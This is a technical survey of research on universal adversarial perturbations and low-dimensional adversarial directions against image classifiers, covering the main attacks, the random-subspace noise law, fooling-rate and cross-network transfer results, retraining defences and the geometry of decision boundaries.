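# Universal adversarial perturbations and low-dimensional adversarial directions

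## Background, 2013–2016: adversarial perturbations and the directions they take

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier predict a different class. The inputs are usually images and the classifiers neural networks, and a person often cannot tell the altered image from the original. Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and can add to any image, and it changes the predicted class for most of them. A low-dimensional attack is a compromise that gives each image its own perturbation but draws them all from one subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

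Work on adversarial perturbations of deep networks dates from 2013. Universal and low-dimensional attacks both depend on how similar the directions that fool a network are from one image to the next, which researchers only partly worked out in the early papers.

### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, is a 28 by 28 greyscale image, so $d = 784$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on ImageNet, has $d = 3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$. A classifier with $L$ classes is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns $L$ scores. The predicted label $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

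The decision boundary between two classes is the surface on which their scores are equal. The shortest perturbation that changes the label of $x$ is normal to the boundary where it meets it, and its length is the distance from $x$ to the boundary. A linear classifier with two classes labels $x$ by the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Its boundary is flat, with normal $w$ at every point, and the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. For a network, replacing $w$ in this ratio with the gradient of the score gives the margin, which only estimates the distance.

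The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change it makes to any single pixel value. The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest size an attacker is allowed, measured in the chosen norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a practical reason for using the $\ell_\infty$ norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Images stored with 8 bits per pixel discard everything below 1/255 of the range, so they argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond when every pixel changes by less than that. In high dimensions the two norms can differ greatly. A pattern that shifts every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by $\epsilon$ has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\epsilon$ but an $\ell_2$ norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, or about $388\epsilon$, where $d = 150{,}528$ is the number of values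 in the image.

Papers also differ in how they count success. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under the perturbation, whether or not the original label was correct. The error rate, used in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023), is the share whose label is wrong after the perturbation. In the tests in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, misclassified 31.3% of clean ImageNet images, so its error rate is 31.3% before any attack, while its fooling rate is zero. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) notes that a measure based on label changes needs no true labels. By such a measure, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, even though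 it is useless.

Three attacks recur throughout this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and takes one step of size $\epsilon$, giving $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. For a linear two-class model, no other perturbation with $\ell_\infty$ norm at most $\epsilon$ increases the loss more. DeepFool instead looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It replaces the network near $x$ with a linear approximation, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. This procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, against 4.7% for FGSM, though FGSM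 does not try to keep the $\ell_2$ norm small. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient-sign steps and, after each one, moves the result back within the allowed distance of $x$.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

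### One vector, one direction, one subspace

The word "universal" is used for several kinds of attack, which give the attacker different amounts of freedom. In the strict sense, it refers to one fixed vector $v$, which the attacker adds to every input without making any further choice. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found the first such vectors for deep networks in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They required that the norm of $v$ stay within a limit and that $\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)$ for at least a chosen share of inputs.

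A universal direction has to meet a weaker requirement than a universal perturbation: either $x+v$ or $x-v$ must change the label, so the attacker may pick the sign for each input. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) adopted this version to study flat boundaries because it suits linear classifiers better. The paper does not keep the two terms separate, since its theorem refers to a "universal noise vector" under a condition that allows either sign. The 2016 paper had already used another variant in one experiment, which fixed the direction and adjusted the step length for each image.

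A two-class linear classifier shows the difference between a shared adversarial direction and a single universal perturbation. Adding $tv$ to any input changes its score by the same amount, $t\,w^\top v$. Suppose $v$ points along $w$ and is long enough to move the farthest input across the boundary. Adding $v$ then flips every input with a negative score and pushes the others deeper into their own class, while subtracting $v$ does the reverse. One direction is therefore enough to fool the classifier on every input if the sign can be chosen for each input, but a single fixed vector fools it only on the inputs in one class. That is half the inputs when the classes are balanced, and 90% when nine in ten are on one side and the sign is chosen to flip them.

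Fawzi and colleagues gave an example in 2015 in which the adversarial direction has an obvious visual meaning. Their images are squares of $\sqrt{d}$ by $\sqrt{d}$ pixels with one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical-line images and darker by $a$ in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by summing the pixels, without using the lines' orientation. The normal to its decision boundary is a uniform change in brightness. Darkening each pixel by slightly more than $a$ changes the classifier's label for every vertical-line image and no horizontal-line image, and brightening does the opposite. The classifier makes no errors on clean images, but their distance to the boundary, $a\sqrt{d}$, can be made arbitrarily small by reducing $a$.

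In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar effect with real data, although nobody was looking for universal perturbations. They trained logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised that to 99%. For this model, FGSM always uses the same pattern, the signs of the weights, and adds it to one digit and subtracts it from the other. The direction is therefore fully universal, but adding the same vector to every image would have caused errors on one digit and made the other harder to misclassify.

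The relation is looser outside the linear case. If a direction fools a share $p$ of the inputs when the sign can be chosen for each input, then either $v$ or $-v$ alone must fool at least $p/2$, since each of those inputs is fooled by at least one of them. The share can be larger with a nonlinear classifier, because both vectors may fool the same input.

The attacker has the most freedom when the inputs share only a subspace $V$ of dimension $m$, fixed in advance. For each input, the attacker then chooses whichever perturbation in $V$ works best. The case $m = 1$ is a single direction with free sign and length, and $m = d$ is the ordinary unrestricted attack on the whole input space. Because the chosen perturbation can differ between inputs, a high success rate inside $V$ is not evidence that any one vector in $V$ fools many of them.

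### Transfer and the importance of direction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial perturbations in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would give an image a chosen wrong label, using a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS) and a penalty on the size of the change. They found one for every sample they tried. They then looked at generality across networks, rather than across images, by asking whether the altered images would also mislead other networks.

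For this test they trained two small networks on one half of the MNIST training images and a third on the other half, then altered test images until the first network misclassified all of them. The second network, which had the same training data but different layer sizes, misclassified 26.2% of these images, and the third misclassified 5.9%. Gaussian noise of about the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly above those on clean images, so the perturbations did transfer to the network with different training data, but only slightly. When they scaled the perturbations up from a standard deviation of 0.062 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 98% and the third's to 43%, while noise of the new size still caused less than 3%. Scaling a perturbation changes its length but not its direction, so these results already suggested that the direction carried over between networks.

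"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling would almost never hit. These pockets would nonetheless be dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every image. The paper also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, could stretch a perturbation. This limit is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The limits for AlexNet's eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is in the hundreds of thousands. Such a bound allows for adversarial perturbations but doesn't prove that any exist, and it doesn't explain why different networks should share them.

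A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the explanation that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of pixels while the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm stays at $\epsilon$, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. A perturbation then only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss. To check this, they moved a single MNIST image along its FGSM direction and found that it kept the wrong label over a wide, continuous range of $\epsilon$. They concluded that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches,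 and that perturbations should therefore carry over from one clean image to another.

As evidence for shared linear behaviour, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on two shallow models, one linear and one a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades with distance from a stored centre. When the deep network and the linear model both misclassified an example, the two models chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. This supports the idea that different models learn similar weights, but it does not test whether a perturbation made for one image also works on another. They reported no fooling rate for that, and their discussion gives a reason to doubt it, because with more than two classes, one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weight vectors of all of them.

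Later experiments showed that the linear explanation was incomplete. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the starting image was negative, and the correlation with the gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. They took this to suggest that subspaces don't capture all of the available attacks.

### Noise in a random subspace

Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range, made digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues explained this difference for linear classifiers by showing that random noise has to be longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation by a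 factor of order $\sqrt{d}$ to change the predicted label, where $d$ is the input dimension.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the range between these two extremes. They drew a random subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ and looked for the shortest perturbation inside $S$ that changes the label. They called this semi-random noise because the perturbation is adversarial but confined to a random subspace. At $m = 1$ it is random noise, and at $m = d$ it is the ordinary worst case.

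The result follows in a few lines for a linear classifier with two classes. A perturbation $r$ changes the score by $w^\top r$. If $r$ must lie in $S$, only the part of $w$ that lies in $S$ contributes, and that part is the projection $P_S w$. The best use of a given length is to move along $P_S w$, so the shortest fooling perturbation in $S$ has length $|f(x)|/\|P_S w\|_2$, against $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$ with no restriction. Writing $n = w/\|w\|_2$ for the unit normal, $r_S^*$ for the restricted minimum and $r^*$ for the unrestricted one,

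$$\frac{\|r_S^*\|_2}{\|r^*\|_2} = \frac{1}{\|P_S n\|_2}.$$

It remains to find the length of $P_S n$. Projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random subspace is the same, up to a rotation, as projecting a random unit vector onto the first $m$ coordinates. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$, and $m$ of them average $m/d$. The projection therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, and the shortest fooling perturbation grows by a factor of about

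$$\sqrt{d/m}.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ when $m = 1$, about 123 when $m = 10$, and 10 when $m$ is 1,505, or 1% of $d$. The shortest GoogLeNet perturbations described above averaged 0.19% of the image's length. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions would therefore need a perturbation of roughly 2% of the image's length, and one restricted to a single random direction would need about 74%.

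The factor is an average. Fawzi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on how far a particular subspace is likely to depart from it, and these bounds tighten as $m$ grows and do not depend on $d$. With 1,000 classes and $m = 1{,}505$, their bounds put the ratio between 9.2 and 10.9 with a probability of at least 90%. The spread is much wider for a single random direction. With two classes, half of all directions need more than about 575 times the shortest distance, so 388 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

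Networks have curved decision boundaries, so whether the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law extends to them depends on how much the boundaries bend. The 2016 paper measures this by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius over the whole boundary between two classes. The law holds, up to constants between roughly 0.9 and 1.5, provided that $\kappa\,\|r\|_2$ is at most about $0.2\,m/d$, where $\|r\|_2$ is the shortest distance to that boundary. A perturbation in a random subspace travels $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the shortest distance, mostly sideways. Over a sideways distance $s$, a curved surface drifts away from its flat approximation by about $\kappa s^2/2$, and this drift has to stay small compared with the shortest distance.

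This condition is strict. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, the ball's radius must be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary, and for a single random direction on an ImageNet network the multiple exceeds 750,000. Nobody could check the condition directly, because $\kappa$ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so the experiment tested the law itself. For each of 1,000 random samples, it drew a new subspace, found the shortest fooling perturbations with a method close to DeepFool, and divided the measured ratio by $\sqrt{d/m}$. A value of 1 means exact agreement with the law.

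| Network and data | $m = d/4$ | $m = d/16$ | $m = d/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth expected from the law | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

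The averages stay within 10% of the law's predictions throughout. The spread also matches the theory. One hundredth of the dimensions is about 8 for an MNIST digit and about 1,505 for an ImageNet photograph, and chance has a much larger effect with the smaller number.

The close fit suggests that the boundaries of these networks are nearly flat in the directions that a random subspace reaches. The authors also plotted slices of the boundary in planes spanned by the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The curves were almost straight except at junctions where the boundaries of two classes meet, which the condition excludes because it treats each pair of classes separately. The curvature of the plotted curves satisfied the condition down to about $m = d/1000$, though the authors acknowledged that the curvature of a slice is not the $\kappa$ of the theorem. Random slices can also miss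 a small set of directions in which the boundary bends sharply, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported such directions in 2017.

One demonstration used the subspace spanned by the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at random positions and sizes. This subspace had about one dimension for every 228 pixel values. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label the image a pineapple. By the law, the shortest perturbation within this subspace that changes the label should be about 15 times as long as the shortest one overall. The example suggests that the subspace need not be strictly random, as long as its statistics are close to those of a random subspace.

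The law applies to random subspaces and the $\ell_2$ norm. An attacker who knows something about the network can choose a better subspace than a random one, and Godfrey and colleagues later measured different exponents for other norms. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the corresponding result for several kinds of purely random noise.

A random vector has only a tiny component along the normal to the decision boundary near any given image, so it would have to be hundreds of times longer than the shortest perturbation to change the label of a typical image. A single small vector that fools a network on most images must therefore exploit something that the boundaries around different images have in common.

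## 2016–2017: one perturbation that fools a network on most images

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a vector in six image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found one for each. They presented the work the following year at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Each perturbation had a norm about 4% of that of a typical image. They added each one, unchanged, to 50,000 photographs not used to compute it. This changed the predicted label for 77.8% to 93.7% of the photographs, depending on the network and the choice of norm.

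### The definition and the algorithm

Write $\mu$ for the distribution of natural images and $\hat{k}(x)$ for the predicted label, as before. A vector $v$ is a universal perturbation if it satisfies two constraints:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\xi$ is the perturbation budget, which most later papers call $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their label. "Universal" means little unless both values are specified, because a perturbation large enough to hide the image would otherwise qualify. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that the strict name would be "$(\delta, \xi)$-universal".

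Nobody can check the second constraint on all natural images, so the algorithm takes a sample $X$ of $m$ images and measures the fraction that $v$ fools. It runs as follows.

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ in $X$. If $v$ already changes its label, leave $v$ alone and go to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra push that takes $x_i + v$ across the decision boundary:
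$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i).$$
4. Add the push to $v$, and project the result onto the ball of radius $\xi$. In other words, replace it with the nearest vector whose norm is at most $\xi$.
5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on $X$. If it is still below $1-\delta$, make another pass.

The third step uses DeepFool, so each push is only approximately the shortest. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the projection shrinks $v$ to length $\xi$ and keeps its direction. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it reduces every pixel change larger than $\xi$ to $\xi$, which also changes the direction of $v$.

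Running the algorithm in the plane shows how the pushes add up. Three images all lie at the origin, so only their boundaries differ. Each boundary is a straight line at distance 1, and the unit normals are $n_1 = (1, 0)$, $n_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $n_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A vector $v$ reaches the boundary of image $i$ when $n_i^\top v \ge 1$. For now, we assume the budget is large enough that the projection has no effect.

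The first image needs a push of $(1, 0)$, so $v$ becomes $(1, 0)$. For the second, $n_2^\top v = 0.8$, which is 0.2 short of 1, so the algorithm adds $0.2 \times (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v$ becomes $(1.16, 0.12)$. For the third, $n_3^\top v = 0.792$, so it adds $0.208 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v$ becomes about $(1.28, 0.29)$. The products with the three normals are now 1.28, 1.20 and 1.00. One vector of length 1.32 therefore fools all three images, each of which would need a push of length 1 on its own.

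The shortest vector that does so is $(1, 0.5)$, with a length of 1.12. Visiting the images in reverse order gives a third answer, about $(1.00, 0.82)$, with a length of 1.30. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't find the smallest vector. They wanted only some vector within the budget, and they later shuffled $X$ to get different solutions.

With a tighter budget of $\xi = 1.2$, the projection in this example shrinks $(1.28, 0.29)$ to about $(1.17, 0.26)$, and the third image goes back to its old label. Further passes have to turn the vector towards $n_3$ again. With $\xi = 1.1$, no vector fools all three images, so the algorithm would never stop if $\delta = 0$. The method also needs normals that point in roughly the same direction, including sign. If a fourth image had its boundary on the opposite side, with normal $(-1, 0)$, no vector of any length could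 fool both it and the first.

The algorithm is also slow. It processes one image at a time, and a pass over $m$ images can take up to $m$ runs of DeepFool. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) attribute its slow convergence to both the one-image-at-a-time processing and the use of DeepFool. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) had already replaced the inner DeepFool loop with a simple gradient step.

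### Fooling rates on six networks

For the main experiment, $X$ held 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, an average of ten per class, and the test set was the 50,000 validation images. The experiment used two budgets, $\xi = 10$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and $\xi = 2{,}000$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Each budget is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average validation image, which is about 250 in $\ell_\infty$ and 50,000 in $\ell_2$.

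The two budgets are still not equivalent. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the second budget of 2,000. A vector of length 2,000 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about 5.

| Network | Fooling rate, $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 | Fooling rate, $\ell_2$ budget of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
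| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

VGG-F and CaffeNet, which have eight layers each, were fooled more often by the $\ell_\infty$ perturbations than by the $\ell_2$ ones. The reverse was true of the four deeper networks, although the $\ell_2$ perturbations allow less total change. Depth gave no clear protection against either kind.

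The algorithm may not find the most effective perturbation, so these rates are lower limits on how vulnerable the networks were. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on five networks at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget. The original algorithm's rates averaged 82.46%, and their method's averaged 95.92%. On VGG-16, the rate rose from 78.3% to 98.43%.

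The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on those used to compute them. The largest drop in fooling rate from $X$ to the validation set was 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 in the $\ell_2$ norm. When $X$ held only 500 images, the perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled a little over 30% of the validation set, compared with 78.9% when $X$ held 10,000. The paper calls the 500-image result remarkable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and at least half of them had no image in $X$.

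Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, ran into the same limit in a small reproduction on VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, with 20 classes and 1,000 images. He aimed for a fooling rate of 80% and got 56%. At an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000, the vector fooled the network on 40% of his validation images, a rate that a random vector reached only at a norm of 10,000.

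Later results suggest that the original algorithm left most of the information in a small sample unused. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, fooled GoogLeNet on 87.9% of the validation set with a perturbation computed from 32 images and their rotated and flipped copies, a higher rate than the original algorithm reached with 10,000 images. Some methods, such as the one in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), use no training images.

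Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested their perturbations on mobile phone photographs. They argued that an adversary could easily use them in the real world, since the attack only requires adding one fixed perturbation to an image. This is true when the attacker can edit the digital image just before the network receives it. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, pointed out that perturbations from existing methods did not survive changes such as rotation or a shift in contrast, which limits their use in practice.

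### Transfer between networks

The next experiment added the perturbation computed for each network to the inputs of the other five. Each row of the table gives the network used to compute the perturbation, and each column gives the network attacked with it. All perturbations have an $\ell_\infty$ norm of at most 10.

| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
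| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

Transfer was strongest between networks of similar design. Perturbations computed for VGG-F and CaffeNet each fooled the other network on more than 70% of images, as did those for VGG-16 and VGG-19. Between other networks, the rates ranged from 39.2% to 64.0%. The rates also depended on the direction of transfer. The VGG-16 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 39.2%.

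Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues highlighted the VGG-19 perturbation, which fooled every other network on more than 53% of images. They called such perturbations "doubly universal", across images and across networks, and concluded that adding this one to a new image would probably fool an unknown network. The VGG-16 perturbation transferred slightly better in their results, with a lowest fooling rate of 55.8%. The experiment includes no fooling rate for random noise of the same $\ell_\infty$ size, so it's hard to say how much of the lower rates is due to the perturbation's particular shape.

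All six networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and all were trained on the same dataset. The claim about unknown networks has not held up well outside that family. Ye and colleagues tested transfer to DeiT, a family of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks fooled the transformers on 12.7% to 32.3% of images, and even between transformers the best rate was 36.8%. The transformers were still vulnerable to universal perturbations computed directly on them, which fooled them on 83% to 93% of images.

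### Many solutions, few labels

A network has more than one universal perturbation. Five runs of the algorithm on GoogLeNet, with $X$ shuffled each time, produced perturbations that looked alike but pointed in very different directions. After scaling to unit length, no two had an inner product above 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so they were close to perpendicular. They could still be related, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 0.003.

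The labels of the perturbed images were much less varied. For GoogLeNet, the authors drew a graph with one node per class and an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ whenever the perturbation made the network classify most images of class $i$ as $j$. The graph had separate pieces, and in each piece nearly all the arrows led to the same class, which they called a dominant label. The algorithm does not target these labels, since it counts any change of label as a success. The authors hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space and so are easy to reach from most images, but they did not measure the regions.

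Ye and colleagues' perturbations concentrated predictions on a single label even more strongly. Across nine networks, the most common label was predicted for between 35% and 93% of the perturbed images, compared with 0.1% for a typical class before the attack. Each network also predicted its most common label when given the perturbation alone. GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 shared the same dominant label, brain coral.

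Dominant labels help to explain how a fixed vector can fool a network on far more than half of all images. Half is the limit for a linear classifier with two balanced classes. With 1,000 balanced classes, a vector that raises the score of one class above all the others would change the label of every image not already in that class, which is a fooling rate of 99.9%. Such a vector only has to line up with the weight vector of one class, not with those of many classes at once, which Goodfellow and colleagues had doubted was possible.

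### Retraining on perturbed images

An obvious defence is to train the network on its universal perturbations. "Universal adversarial perturbations" tested this on VGG-F, the most vulnerable of the six networks in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The network trained for five more epochs, or passes through the training data. Each training image had an even chance of staying clean or receiving a perturbation drawn at random from ten computed in advance. The perturbation was scaled for each image to the smallest multiple that fooled the network, which led to less overfitting than adding it at full size.

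Then they ran the algorithm again on the retrained network. This is the right test because a real attacker would also compute a new perturbation. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and the error rate on clean images rose slightly. A second round, with ten new perturbations and five more epochs, raised the fooling rate to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

The weak result may be due to the variety of universal perturbations. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that a network can become robust to ten directions and remain vulnerable to many others. In their survey, Zhang, Benz and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed pool, since a network trained on perturbations computed in advance can be expected to resist only those. Later defences recompute the perturbation while the network trains.

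### A subspace of boundary normals

The 2016 paper ends with a first attempt to explain why universal perturbations work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began by comparing the universal perturbation for CaffeNet with other vectors scaled to the same $\ell_2$ norm. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of the validation images, and a random vector did so on 10%. The adversarial perturbation of a single randomly chosen image, the sum of the adversarial perturbations of all images in $X$, and the average ImageNet image also did much worse than the universal perturbation. A perturbation made for one image therefore does not simply carry over to the rest, and adding up many of them doesn't help enough. The algorithm checks each image against the current vector and adds only what is still needed to fool the network, and this matters a great deal.

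*Universal adversarial perturbations* uses the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law with $m = 1$ to estimate that a random perturbation must have a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images, ten times the length of the universal one. Dividing this length by $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$ gives a distance of roughly 50 from a typical image to its nearest decision boundary. The universal perturbation is therefore about 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation that fools the network on a single typical image.

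If the boundary normals near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be much longer. Suppose the normals of $n$ images were all perpendicular to each other and every boundary were flat and 50 away. The shortest vector that reached all $n$ boundaries would then have length $50\sqrt{n}$. A vector of length 2,000 would cover about 1,600 of the 10,000 images in $X$, and it would do no better than random noise on new images. The measured rates, above 80% on both sets, would be impossible for such a network. The same calculation may help to explain the poor result with 500 images. Reaching 500 unrelated boundaries takes a length of only about 1,100, so an algorithm allowed a length of 2,000 can fit each of the 500 images individually without finding anything they share.

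To measure what the normals have in common, the authors computed the shortest adversarial perturbation $r(x)$ for each of $n$ validation images. Each $r(x)$ gives one boundary normal, so they scaled it to unit length and made it a column of a matrix:

$$N = \left[ \frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\; \cdots \;\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2} \right].$$

The singular vectors of $N$ are the directions along which the normals line up best, in order, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how well they line up with each. The columns have unit length, so the squared singular values add up to $n$, and $\sigma_i^2/n$ is the share of the normals' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals are parallel, so every singular value except $\sigma_1$ is zero. Random normals in a high-dimensional space have their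 squared length spread almost evenly across directions, so the singular values fall slowly.

In the example with three images, the first singular direction is about $(0.86, 0.52)$ and accounts for 86% of the total. Adding a vector of length 1.17 in this direction fools the network on all three images, but adding the same vector with its sign reversed fools it on none. The singular values don't depend on the sign, so they can't be used to choose between the two vectors.

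For CaffeNet, the singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random unit vectors. The authors inferred that most boundary normals near natural images lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar pattern on MNIST, where most perturbations from the fast gradient sign method lay in the span of the first few singular vectors.

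"Universal adversarial perturbations" then tested whether the subspace was useful to an attacker. A random vector of norm 2,000, drawn from the span of the first 100 singular vectors (less than 0.1% of the input dimensions), fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that had not been used to compute those singular vectors. This is good evidence that the subspace captures something general about the network, because the vector was random within the subspace and the images were new. The low inner products between different universal perturbations are consistent with this, since a 100-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular vectors.

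Flat boundaries would explain a rate of about this size. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along any unit normal in the subspace. The boundary is about 50 away. If the component is normally distributed, it exceeds 50 with the right sign about 40% of the time. In the whole input space the typical component is only about 5, so the 10% of images that random noise did fool must lie much closer to a boundary than most. The estimate assumes that the normals lie entirely in the subspace and that all images are equally far from the boundary. Neither assumption is true, so the close match with 38% is partly luck.

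The optimised perturbation's 85% is harder to explain this way. *Universal adversarial perturbations* attributes it to the algorithm picking the direction in the subspace that fools the most images, rather than a random one. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how much of the optimised vector lies in the subspace, or how many images the best vector inside it could fool. The sign of the vector is another problem. If each image had a single flat boundary nearby, $v$ and $-v$ could never both fool it, so random vectors from the subspace would fool at most half of all images on average, whatever their length. To get to 85%, the normals must lean towards one side, or most images must have a boundary with the same dominant label within reach, or the boundaries must bend towards the images. The singular values of $N$ don't depend on the signs of the normals, on farther boundaries or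 on how the boundaries bend. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves called correlated normals a partial explanation and turned to the curvature of the boundary.

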